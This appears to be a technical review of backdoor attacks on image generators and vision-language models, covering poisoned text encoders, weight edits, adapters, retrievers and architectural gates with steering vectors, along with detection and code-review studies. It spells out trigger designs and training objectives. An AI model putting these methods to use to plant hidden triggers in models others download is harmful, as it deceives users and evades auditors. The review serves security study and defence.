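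*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants the model to draw a gun whenever a prompt contains the words "beautiful cat", as in "a photo of a beautiful cat".

The program first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The Latin letter o and the Cyrillic letter о look the same, but they have different character codes and so produce different tokens. A trigger can therefore be a change that the user cannot see.

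The text encoder turns the tokens into a list of vectors, the embedding $c$. The vector for one word also depends on other words in the prompt, so "cat" has a different vector after "beautiful" than after "angry". In each cross-attention layer, the denoising network multiplies the embedding by two matrices to obtain the keys and values:

$$K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c$$

The keys determine how much weight each region of the image gives to each token, and the values determine what the region receives from that token. In a clean model, the regions where the cat is forming therefore draw mainly on the value for "cat" at each denoising step.

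An attacker can change the result at several points along this path. They can train the text encoder so that "a photo of a beautiful cat" produces almost the same embedding as "a photo of a gun", and the unmodified denoising network then draws a gun. They can instead leave the embedding alone and change $W_K$ and $W_V$, so that the vectors for "beautiful cat" produce the keys and values of "gun". They can also retrain the whole denoising network until its noise estimates lead to a gun, without deciding in advance which layers matter.

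### The text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The title refers to the internet prank of sending people to a Rick Astley video without warning. In the paper's main illustration, a prompt about a boat on a lake produces a picture of Astley because one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which is public, and a collection of English captions, but no pictures or access to the victim's system. The victim only has to download the altered encoder, for example from a web address that resembles the real one.

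Struppek and colleagues started with two identical copies of the encoder. They froze one copy, $E$, and trained the other, $\tilde E$, with two goals:

$$L=d\big(\tilde E(w),E(w)\big)+\beta\, d\big(\tilde E(v\oplus t),E(y)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings, $w$ is an ordinary prompt, $v\oplus t$ is a prompt containing the trigger, and $y$ is the target prompt. The first term keeps the new encoder's output close to the old one's on ordinary prompts. The second makes a triggered prompt produce the embedding of the target prompt, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

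In one version of the attack, the target prompt replaces everything the user wrote. In the other, the trigger adds an attribute and leaves the rest of the prompt in place, so the user might get the requested scene in black and white.

Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate would describe these results poorly, because a picture can match a description more or less closely. They used a clean copy of CLIP, which compares pictures with text, to measure how similar the triggered pictures were to the target prompt. The average similarity was 30.8%, compared with 30.3% when they typed target prompts directly into the clean model. When they trained an encoder without the backdoor term, the trigger produced pictures with a similarity of only 15.7%. The trigger thus worked about as well as typing the target prompt. The difference between 30.8% and 30.3% means little, since the first figure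 covers five target prompts and the second covers 35.

On ordinary prompts, the FID rose from 17.05 to 17.54. The encoder's accuracy in a separate image-classification test fell from 69.8% to 69.2%. Keeping both changes this small depends on the first term of the loss. When Struppek and colleagues removed that term, the FID rose to about 155 and the accuracy fell to 2%.

A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character. The attack became somewhat less precise with many target prompts, but the triggers still worked. Struppek and colleagues also put this encoder, unchanged, into an image search engine. When they ran the same query 32 times, each with a different trigger character, the search engine returned pictures close to the corresponding target prompts. A backdoor in a text encoder can therefore work in a system the attacker has never seen.

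The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one altered character. Attributes also failed to change the appearance of some celebrities. More fundamentally, the encoder can only redirect a prompt to something the generator can already draw from a description, so it cannot put an exact logo in the corner of every picture.

Struppek and colleagues also used the method to make a model safer. They treated words associated with nudity as triggers and trained the encoder to ignore them. This suppressed explicit pictures when prompts contained those words, although an indirect phrase such as "taking a shower" could still produce them.

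### The denoising network

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) argued that attacking the text encoder gives limited control over the picture because it does not affect the diffusion process. Their attack, BadT2I, trains the denoising network without changing the text encoder. They assume the attacker controls the training, either because the victim has outsourced it or because the attacker publishes the finished model. They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4, usually with an invisible character as the trigger.

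BadT2I has three kinds of target: a patch in the upper-left corner, a different object, or a different style. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) lists the same three kinds among the possible targets in generative models.

The patch version resembles Gu and colleagues' attack on the road-sign classifier. Zhai and colleagues pasted a small picture onto the training images and added the trigger to the images' captions. They trained the network on these pairs with its ordinary noise-estimation loss. A second loss term compared the network's output on clean pairs with that of a frozen copy of the original network. Struppek and colleagues had made a similar comparison with the encoder.

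For the object version, they wanted a prompt about a dog to produce a cat. They took 250 pictures of cats, replaced "cat" with "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. The frozen copy received the same noisy picture with the original caption, and its estimate served as the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{object}}=\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{trigger, dog}})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{cat}})\right\|^2$$

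Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent representation of a cat picture, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network in training and $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen copy. The network can already draw cats, so the training only has to link the triggered dog caption to this ability. Another 250 pictures, of dogs, helped preserve its response to captions without the trigger. The style version works the same way, except that the frozen copy's caption includes words such as "oil painting".

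The results were:

| Target | FID on ordinary prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 12.97 | – |
| Patch: landscape | 13.00 | 97.8% |
| Patch: drawn face | 13.30 | 88.5% |
| Patch: letter M | 13.44 | 98.8% |
| Dog becomes cat | 12.75 | 65.8% |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 12.95 | 73.0% |
| Black-and-white photo | 13.16 | 75.7% |
| Watercolour painting | 13.25 | 60.1% |
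| Oil painting | 13.16 | 64.9% |

The patches were more reliable than the objects and styles, and they needed only about 2,000 training steps instead of 8,000. This is plausible because a patch is the same in every picture, while an object such as a cat has to fit a new scene each time. Zhai and colleagues trained separate classifiers to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The table gives raw success rates, which would include any picture that had the target style even without an attack.

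The attention maps show which parts of the picture the trigger influenced. In the patch model, the trigger's attention was on the corner with the patch. In the dog-to-cat model, it was on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style model, it covered the whole picture. The object backdoor also generalised to a word that had not appeared in the training captions, as a triggered prompt with "puppy" produced a kitten.

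Zhai and colleagues then tried an ordinary phrase, "I love diffusion", as the trigger for a patch. With plain training on poisoned pairs, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of these words. They solved this by including prompts with incomplete or misplaced triggers among the clean examples, which taught the model not to add the patch in those cases.

The patch backdoor survived 10,000 steps of normal fine-tuning, after which the mean squared error between the generated patch and the target was still only 0.068. It disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning captions contained the trigger in its original position and the pictures had no patch. A user who knows the trigger can therefore remove the backdoor this way, but other users have no reason to put the trigger in their captions.

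### The cross-attention matrices

Wang and colleagues' attack, EvilEdit, calculates new values for the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly instead of training the model. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights but no pictures or captions. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the edited model under a name that looks official, such as "runwaym1" instead of "runwayml".

Let $c_{tr}$ be the embedding of the trigger and $c_{ta}$ that of the target. For each matrix $W$, EvilEdit looks for a replacement $W^*$ that turns the trigger into what $W$ makes of the target and otherwise stays close to $W$:

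$$W^*=\arg\min_{W'}\;\left\|W'c_{tr}-Wc_{ta}\right\|^2+\lambda\left\|W'-W\right\|^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. If the trigger and the target are single vectors, it is

$$W^*=W+\frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{\top}}{\|c_{tr}\|^2+\lambda}$$

For example, if the trigger vector has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the edit moves the trigger's projection 1/1.25, or 80%, of the way to the target's. By the same formula, the projection of a vector at right angles to the trigger does not change, but that of a vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the trigger moves half as far as the trigger's, in the same direction.

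When the trigger is a phrase, the edit may also affect its separate words. For example, "cat" has much in common with "beautiful cat", so an edit that makes "beautiful cat" produce a gun may also distort pictures of ordinary cats. Wang and colleagues therefore add a protected list of the trigger's separate words and require their projections to stay the same. The target can also be a particular picture. In that case, the attacker first uses textual inversion, which finds an embedding for the picture by optimisation, and then replaces $c_{ta}$ with that embedding.

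In tests on Stable Diffusion, the edit took less than a second on one consumer graphics card and changed 2.2% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues report best-case success rates of 100% before and 90% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning all of the model's parameters. They also report smaller side effects on ordinary prompts than earlier attacks had.

Another of their examples makes the model draw speed-limit signs when the user asks for a stop sign. If someone trained a traffic-sign classifier on such pictures without checking them, the classifier could learn the same confusion that Gu and colleagues had produced with a sticker. However, this backdoor would soon be noticed, because anyone who asks for a stop sign activates it. The trigger also affects what clean performance means, since prompts about stop signs no longer count as ordinary prompts.

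### Personalisation with a few pictures

Personalisation methods teach a generator a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few pictures. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used these methods to link a trigger to a subject the attacker chooses. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, list textual inversion and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the generator, among the methods that such attacks can use.

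Huang and colleagues distinguish between triggers that are new tokens and triggers made from existing tokens. They recommend new tokens, which they found more effective, less conspicuous and less harmful to the model's normal behaviour. New tokens do less harm because they have no earlier meaning, whereas an attack that uses existing words has to override a meaning that people already use in other prompts.

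The disadvantage of a new token is that nobody types it by accident, so the attacker has to get it into the victim's prompt, for example by publishing a prompt that contains it.

### Training only part of the denoising network

BadT2I trains the entire denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a U-Net with 859 million parameters. A U-Net reduces the image to a coarser grid, then enlarges it in a series of upsampling blocks. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that training a small part of these upsampling blocks was enough to plant a backdoor. The last upsampling block was especially important. The normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, had changed the most in backdoored networks.

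Wu and colleagues measured the cost of several attacks on the same type of graphics card, an NVIDIA A40, with 20,000 training examples:

| Attack | Part trained | Parameters trained | Graphics memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network and text encoder | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
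| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | Part of the upsampling blocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks needed about 30% of the memory and 19% of the time of BadT2I. It had a smaller advantage over the text-encoder attack, which needed only slightly more memory. The row for VillanDiffusion describes a more computationally demanding version than the original, in which Chou and colleagues trained a small adapter and left the text encoder unchanged. The times in the table do not show how long each attack needs to succeed. Struppek and colleagues planted a backdoor in about 100 seconds, and EvilEdit, which is not in the table, takes less than one second.

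The attacker in BadBlocks controls the fine-tuning, including the data and the choice of weights to train. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 and on Realistic Vision v4.0, using an invisible character, a phrase and a Greek letter as triggers. The attack succeeded in more than 99% of cases on all three models, with success judged by how closely the output resembled the target picture. These rates are not comparable with the 60% to 76% that BadT2I achieved for objects and styles, because copying one picture is easier than changing an object in any scene.

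On ordinary prompts, the FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and fell slightly for the other two models. Wu and colleagues compare the first result with a method that trained the U-Net at the same poisoning rate and made the FID 73.4% worse. Zhai and colleagues had reported an increase of at most 3.6% for BadT2I, so the method in this comparison was probably a less careful version of BadT2I, perhaps without the term that protects ordinary prompts.

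*STEDiff* (2026) takes the idea of partial training further. Pan and colleagues argue that attacks on diffusion models are redundant in space and time, so an attacker can plant a backdoor without training every part of the network for every denoising step. Li, Liu and colleagues say in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) that the resulting attack, STEBA, uses this redundancy to reduce computation and memory. They tested their detector against a version of STEBA with the trigger "A Object:" at the start of the prompt.

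Cheaper attacks matter mainly because more people could carry them out. Even BadT2I needed only a few professional graphics cards, which any company could rent for a tiny fraction of the cost of training Stable Diffusion from scratch. Wu and colleagues report that BadBlocks also works on a consumer card with 12 GB of memory. Hardware is then no obstacle for an individual, and the harder part is persuading someone to use the altered model.

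### A backdoor in an adapter

MasqLoRA (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor in a separate LoRA adapter, which Li and colleagues describe as the means of attack. The attacker only has to offer an attractive adapter, such as one for a drawing style, and does not need to replace the victim's copy of Stable Diffusion.

The adapter's changes to the large model's weights can contain both the advertised style and the backdoor. In their trial, Li and colleagues used the trigger "cool car", a phrase people might well type.

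An adapter is a good place to hide a backdoor because users expect it to change the pictures. If colours or faces look slightly different after they attach it, they will probably assume the new style is responsible.

An official copy of Stable Diffusion doesn't protect a user who later downloads a backdoored adapter, and testing the base model alone won't reveal the backdoor. But the original weights remain intact, so a user who suspects the adapter can detach it and have a clean model again. Someone whose model was altered by BadT2I or EvilEdit would need to find a clean copy or repair the model.

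### Generators that retrieve pictures

Some diffusion models look up related pictures in a database and use them as extra guidance. These models can be smaller because they don't have to store as much visual information in their weights. *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadRDM, a method for attacking this type of system.

The retriever, a separate model, turns the prompt and the pictures into vectors and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest to the prompt's. Developers train it by contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of matching texts and pictures closer together and the rest further apart. Fang and colleagues added a few pictures to the database to represent the harmful target. They then trained the retriever in the same way but with a malicious set of matches, so that the vectors of text containing the trigger moved close to those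 of the planted pictures.

When a prompt contains the trigger, the altered retriever returns the planted pictures, which guide the generator to the attacker's target. The attack does not depend on a hidden association in the generator's weights. It resembles the attack on the text encoder, in which misleading input also steers an unaltered generator.

The attacker needs to change both the database and the retriever. If the operator removes the planted pictures, the trigger still changes what the retriever searches for, but the retriever no longer finds the intended target. Replacing the retriever with a clean one also breaks the connection between the trigger and the planted pictures. Neither remedy is available for the attacks on Stable Diffusion described above, because those models do not retrieve images.

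Fang and colleagues report that the attack was effective on two common tasks, preserved the system's usefulness on ordinary inputs and still worked against common defences. The attack works only on generators with a database, so these results are not further evidence about ordinary text-to-image models.

### Attacks that need only poisoned data

In most of these experiments the attacker does more than supply bad data, although several of the papers use the word "poisoning". Struppek and colleagues train the encoder with a special loss, and EvilEdit edits the weights. The object and style versions of BadT2I need a frozen copy of the model to provide the correct answers, and BadBlocks freezes most of the network during training. Personalisation needs only a few pictures, but whoever runs it also chooses the word that the model will associate with them. An outsider who slipped a bad picture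 into the set would not control that word.

The patch version of BadT2I comes closest to an attack through data alone. Zhai and colleagues also ran it without the protective term, training the network on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs. The attack still worked, and the patch became more accurate as the poisoning rate rose. But patch accuracy and the FID on ordinary prompts were always worse than with the protective term.

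The experiments by Zhai and colleagues show that text-to-image models can learn a backdoor from altered image-text pairs without any change to the loss. The researchers fine-tuned a finished model for 4,000 steps and chose the poisoning rate themselves, so their results don't show that someone could plant a backdoor by posting pictures online and waiting for a company to collect them. An outsider would usually supply a much smaller share of the data for a much longer training run, and could not prevent the developer from filtering out the altered data.

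### The range of triggers and models

The experiments cover few triggers and few models. In detailed tests of their attack, Struppek and colleagues mostly used characters that look like the letter o. The Greek, Korean and Armenian characters gave nearly the same results as the Cyrillic one, which suggests that the exact character matters little. Zhai and colleagues used an invisible character for all the results in their table and tried the ordinary phrase only with a patch.

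Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise earlier attacks for depending on unnatural prompts that are hard to read. The criticism is fair for some triggers, but others, such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car", are normal phrases. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe a newer attack, IBA, that builds the trigger into natural, grammatical sentences.

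Struppek and colleagues suggest inserting a rare trigger, such as a Cyrillic o, into the victim's prompt through a tool that offers to improve prompts and secretly swaps a letter. Users may type a common phrase without such a tool, but they can activate the backdoor by accident and expose the attack, as with the painting styles that Gungnir uses as triggers.

Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5 and v2.1 all use a U-Net and a CLIP-type text encoder. Anyone can download them, which makes them convenient to study. Struppek and colleagues chose v1.4 partly because other good generators were available only through a restricted interface or not at all. They expected other encoders to be equally vulnerable but did not test this. Li, Liu and colleagues have since tested their detector on Stable Diffusion v3.5 and PixArt-α, which use transformers for denoising. This implies that at least some of the attacks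 can carry over to newer designs, but it gives little evidence of how reliable they are there.

FID scores for ordinary prompts are also hard to compare between papers. Struppek and colleagues measured an FID of 17.05 for the clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Zhai and colleagues measured 12.97 for the same model. Both used 10,000 captions from the same collection, so the difference must come from how they generated the pictures or calculated the score. This difference is several times larger than the change either group attributed to a backdoor. A user who compared a downloaded model's FID with a published one could therefore easily miss a backdoor, or suspect one in a clean model.

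## Experiments that change the model's program

A downloaded model consists of weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a program that combines those numbers with the input. Most of the attacks on Stable Diffusion, including EvilEdit, change the weights. A structural backdoor, also called an architectural backdoor, is in the program. The attacker adds a few operations that check the input for the trigger and alter the model's internal signals if it is present. The attacker does not need to poison any data or control the training.

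Gu and colleagues had assumed that the user chooses the network's architecture, which rules out such an attack, but many people copy it from someone else's code. As Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, slightly different versions of even well-known networks circulate, so a small deviation does not look suspicious.

### A classifier that kept its backdoor after retraining

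Bober-Irizar and colleagues started with AlexNet, an older image classifier with a pooling layer in the middle that shrinks the signals from the earlier layers to a fixed size. They added a second connection that runs from the original picture through a trigger detector to this layer, bypassing the earlier layers.

The trigger is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 black and white pixels. Half of the detector responds to bright pixels and half to dark ones, and the program multiplies the two results. The checkerboard activates both halves in the same small area and gives a large product, while a white wall activates only the bright half and gives a small one. The pooling layer adds this product to its normal output, where a large product outweighs the signals from the rest of the network.

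Before any retraining, the best structurally backdoored network had an accuracy of 80.2% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.0% on pictures with the checkerboard, the same as guessing among ten classes. A network with a BadNets backdoor had similar accuracies of 81.2% and 10.1%. A simulated user then erased all the weights and trained each network from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. This removed the BadNets backdoor, but the checkerboard still reduced the structurally backdoored network's accuracy to chance level, and in one set of examples the network labelled every face as Will Smith.

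The backdoor survived because retraining changes only weights, and the detector has none. The detector also takes the original image as input. If it took the output of a convolutional layer instead, the attacker would have to know what that layer will learn before the user trains it.

A second condition is that the detector must stay inactive during training. If it responds to ordinary pictures, the network makes errors on them, and training corrects these errors by adjusting the other weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that in some designs the network could learn a copy of the backdoor's signal and subtract it. They also used a search program to design backdoored architectures. These lost their backdoors within a few passes through the training data, except when the trigger could not occur in a real picture, such as a negative pixel value.

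This attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the backdoor disrupts the network without steering it towards any particular label. The label "Will Smith" arose by chance in that training run.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. They built detectors from logic gates, which they assembled from ordinary operations without weights. Such a detector can recognise any pattern the attacker chooses, and its output $d(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. In a simple version, the program multiplies the classifier's output $f(x)$ by a factor that depends on the detector:

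$$f^*(x)=f(x)\,\big(1-d(x)\big)$$

The factor is 1 when the trigger is absent, which leaves the output unchanged, and 0 when it is present, which erases the output whatever the weights are. Other versions replace the output with the attacker's label.

Langford and colleagues implemented twelve types of structural backdoor on CIFAR-10. All of them succeeded in 100% of attacks and left clean accuracy unchanged. When the researchers trained a network with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical to the last bit. Testing accuracy on clean pictures would therefore not expose these backdoors, even with the class-by-class check that could have raised suspicion about Gu and colleagues' road-sign network. The only sign would be a small delay, with a median slowdown of 5.4% across the twelve types.

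### A gate and a steering vector

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, published by Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues in July 2026, describes an attack on image generators, which have no label to overwrite. The attacker distributes a model together with its program, for example through the public repository Hugging Face, and the user has to allow the model's own code to run. Models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same permission, so the request is not a warning sign in itself.

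The attack changes the internal representation $h$, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next:

$$\tilde h=h+s\,T(x)$$

The gate $T(x)$ compares the number of each token in the prompt with the number of the trigger token. It is 1 if any of them match and otherwise 0 for all practical purposes. The steering vector $s$ is fixed before the attacker releases the model. To calculate it, the attacker writes a set $B$ of ordinary prompts and a set $A$ of prompts that contain the desired concept. One of the published pairs is "Couple on beach" and "Couple on beach with weapons". The attacker runs both sets through the model and takes the difference between their mean representations:

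$$s=\lambda\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction of this kind largely controls whether a language model refuses a request.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, the first for how strongly the prompt describes an outdoor scene and the second for how violent the prompt is. Real representations are much longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. Two ordinary prompts have the representations (4, 1) and (2, 1), so their mean is (3, 1). Two violent prompts have the representations (4, 4) and (3, 6), so their mean is (3.5, 5). If $\lambda$ is 1, the steering vector is (0.5, 4).

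Suppose a user enters a prompt with the representation (1, 1). It stays there unless the trigger is present, in which case it moves to (1.5, 5). The prompt is then as violent as the average prompt in $A$, but the scene is still mostly indoors. A second prompt at (5, 1) would move to (5.5, 5), so the two prompts would remain as far apart as before and the generator could still draw two different scenes. If $\lambda$ were 3, the first prompt would move to (2.5, 13), far beyond any prompt in $A$. In the experiments, too much steering damaged the pictures.

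### Results for image generators

Briglia and colleagues put the gate into the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of", and the target was a picture containing nudity or violence. All the prompts were harmless. Most were captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A smaller set of 463 consisted of cleaned-up prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an earlier attack on image generators. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, decided whether the concept was present:

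| Model | Prompts | Nudity without trigger | Nudity with trigger | Violence with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | COCO | 0.3% | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MMA-Diffusion | 2.4% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | COCO | 0.6% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| FLUX-1 | COCO | 0.8% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| FLUX-1 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8% | 95.7% | 99.6% |

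Without the trigger, InstructBLIP found violence in fewer than 0.5% of the pictures in every test.

The choice of prompts made a large difference for the two Stable Diffusion models. Many COCO captions describe food, furniture or traffic, and such scenes are harder to turn into nudes than scenes that already contain a person. This may explain much of the difference, although the researchers did not test it.

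Briglia and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on the newer models because their text encoders are more powerful, but the paper's data make this doubtful. They chose the strength $\lambda$ separately for each model and used a value eight times as high for FLUX-1 as for Stable Diffusion. With the lower value, FLUX-1 produced nudity for 18.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, fewer than either Stable Diffusion model. Steering vectors also differ in length between models, so even equal values of $\lambda$ would not make the comparison fair.

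The results still extend the evidence to newer generators that use transformers. A gate in the text encoder works with these as well as with a U-Net because it changes the prompt's representation before the denoising network receives it. Like Struppek and colleagues' altered encoder, the gate can only make the generator draw things it can already draw.

Briglia and colleagues argue mainly from the formula that the backdoor does not affect performance on clean inputs. If $T(x)$ is 0, the program adds nothing, so the model calculates what it would have calculated without the backdoor. They also tested two models that answer questions about pictures and found that accuracy on clean inputs did not change. They do not compare FID scores for the image generators, but there is little reason to expect a difference.

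In one question-answering test that imitates advertising, the trigger was the word "car", and the attacker wanted the model to name BMW as the brand of any vehicle. On 7,517 photographs of other makes, LLaVA gave the wrong brand 99.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL 99.1%. A gate can therefore promote one company as well as a broad concept such as violence.

### A ranking test, and the gap for recommenders

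Briglia and colleagues also attacked BLIP, a model that ranks pictures by how well they match a text. The queries were captions of photographs showing people. The attacker wanted the top result to show a woman in one version and a man in the other, with "male" or "female" as the trigger. The researchers measured how often the top picture showed the desired gender, how often it was the photograph the caption belonged to, and how well it matched the query according to an untampered BLIP:

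| Attack | Trigger | Top picture shows desired gender | Top picture is the correct one | Match with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards women | No | 15.2% | 34.8% | 0.497 |
| Towards women | Yes | 65.1% | 11.7% | 0.431 |
| Towards men | No | 30.8% | 44.8% | 0.495 |
| Towards men | Yes | 75.9% | 15.6% | 0.438 |

The trigger raised the share of the desired gender by 45 to 50 percentage points and reduced the share of correct top results by about two thirds. Some of this loss comes with the attack's goal, since the top result for a caption about a man cannot be both the correct photograph and a picture of a woman. The match between the top pictures and the query fell much less, so the new pictures were usually still related to it. Adding the vector in the last layers made nearly every top picture show the desired gender, but almost none was the correct one.

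This is the closest evidence for recommenders, but the setup is quite different. BLIP receives a description of what the user wants, whereas a recommender has to infer it from past choices. The attack also favoured a large group of pictures, while a seller would want to promote a single product.

No experiment has turned up that shows a structural backdoor in a recommender built on a language model, although one may exist. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), mentions these recommenders only as an example of how far backdoors in general have spread. The method could plausibly carry over, because a gate could detect a trigger word in the item titles that LLaRA and TALLRec receive in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fixed vector could lift one chosen item above the others in a candidate pool without making the recommendations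 visibly worse.

### People reviewing the code

A structural backdoor is visible in the model's program or in its computation graph, the list of operations that the computer carries out. Two small studies tested whether people notice it.

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part of the study, the participants, who did not know about the backdoors, compared pairs of programs for image classifiers. They had one minute for each program and chose the one they preferred from each pair. When one program in a pair had a backdoor, they chose it in 12 of 36 cases, mostly for reasons such as coding style or familiarity.

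In the second part, the researchers explained what a structural backdoor is and gave the participants two minutes per program to look for one. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%. They also suspected a harmless component in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean programs, or 40%, so a participant's suspicion was weak evidence of a backdoor. The success rate ranged from four of five reviews for one program to one of eight for another.

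Childress and colleagues describe this result as showing that 37% of professional reviewers noticed the backdoor. But the 37% is a share of reviews, and at least ten of the eleven participants were students. The study provides no evidence about professional security reviewers, who might do better, especially if given more than two minutes.

Langford and colleagues also gave six backdoored programs to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors, and GPT-3.5 almost none. Both systems are obsolete, and current models could perform very differently.

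The study by Briglia and colleagues had 14 participants: one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. They received four files: a clean and a backdoored version of the program for Qwen3-VL, and the same for BLIP. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. During the first 15 minutes, the participants only had to say which version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version for Qwen3-VL, ten chose it for BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a file might contain a backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them another five minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

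That is one success in 28 attempts, far below the 37% in the earlier study. The rates are not directly comparable, because the programs were different and the second group had to check four long files in five minutes. The second task was easier than a real review in one respect, since participants had the right files and did not have to search a whole repository.

Neither study tested the most obvious check, an automatic line-by-line comparison of the code with a trusted copy. This would list the added lines even if a reader took them for normal code. However, a trusted copy may not exist for a model with a new architecture.

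### Auditing the program and the running model

An audit that covers only the weights can miss a structural backdoor. In Langford and colleagues' experiment, the clean and backdoored networks had identical weights, so any method that searches weights for anomalies would give the same result for both. The attack by Briglia and colleagues leaves slightly more evidence, because the distributed files must contain the steering vector. They stored it outside the list of trainable weights, so a tool that inspects only that list would miss it. Comparing all the stored values with those of the official model would reveal an extra entry.

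Langford and colleagues recommend examining the computation graph after all automatic optimisation, since this is the version that runs. The auditor follows the raw input through the graph and checks whether it reaches a later layer by a path without trainable weights. The final outputs and any frozen layers need the same check, because a backdoor's detector can use these as well. This method can miss backdoors, because some drawing tools show only components with trainable weights and therefore leave out most structural backdoors. It can also raise false alarms, because some legitimate networks have odd-looking side paths. Langford and colleagues give the example of YOLOv5, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, whose harmless graph looks as if it contained a backdoor.

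Briglia and colleagues call for audits of executable logic too, but their detector monitors hidden states rather than the program. Hidden states are the representations that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. Adjacent layers normally have similar representations, but the steering vector causes a sudden change of direction. In the two-dimensional example, the gate moved a prompt from (1, 1) to (1.5, 5). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.88, whereas an unchanged representation would give 1. The detector records this similarity for every pair of adjacent layers. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that deviate from it.

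The researchers tested the detector on the ranking attack and on another attack, which made Qwen3-VL refuse harmless questions:

| Model | Triggered inputs flagged | False-positive rate | Trigger correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (ranking) | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (refusals) | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% | 99.8% |

The last column shows how often the detector's follow-up analysis identified the trigger as the word that most influenced the alarm. Knowing the trigger lets an auditor reproduce the fault and look for the code responsible.

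The false-positive rates would be a problem in a busy service. If one query in 10,000 contained the trigger, the operator would receive roughly 1,000 false alarms for every real one with BLIP and about 260 with Qwen3-VL. The detector can find a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger, so it cannot certify a model before release. Briglia and colleagues did not test it on image generators, and they warn that an attacker who knows about it could design a backdoor that disturbs the hidden states less.

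### Retraining, replacing the code and trusted implementations

The gate stays in the program after retraining, but its effect may become useless to the attacker. The classifier backdoors survive retraining from scratch because they flood the network with large numbers or overwrite its output, and neither method depends on what the network has learned. A steering vector, however, points towards "violence" only in the representations of the model the attacker calculated it for. A model trained from scratch would arrange its representations differently, so the same vector would probably push its pictures in an arbitrary direction.

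However, few users retrain a large image generator from scratch. Most fine-tune it briefly, which changes its representations much less. Briglia and colleagues argue that their backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning because the gate has no trainable weights. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Fine-tuning on the trigger together with normal pictures, which removed the BadT2I backdoor, could also work here. The model's other weights might learn to cancel the steering vector, as they did in some of Bober-Irizar and colleagues' designs. This training would fail against the version that multiplies the output by zero, because the network can't learn anything from the triggered examples. A user who knows the trigger can usually find the gate and delete it instead.

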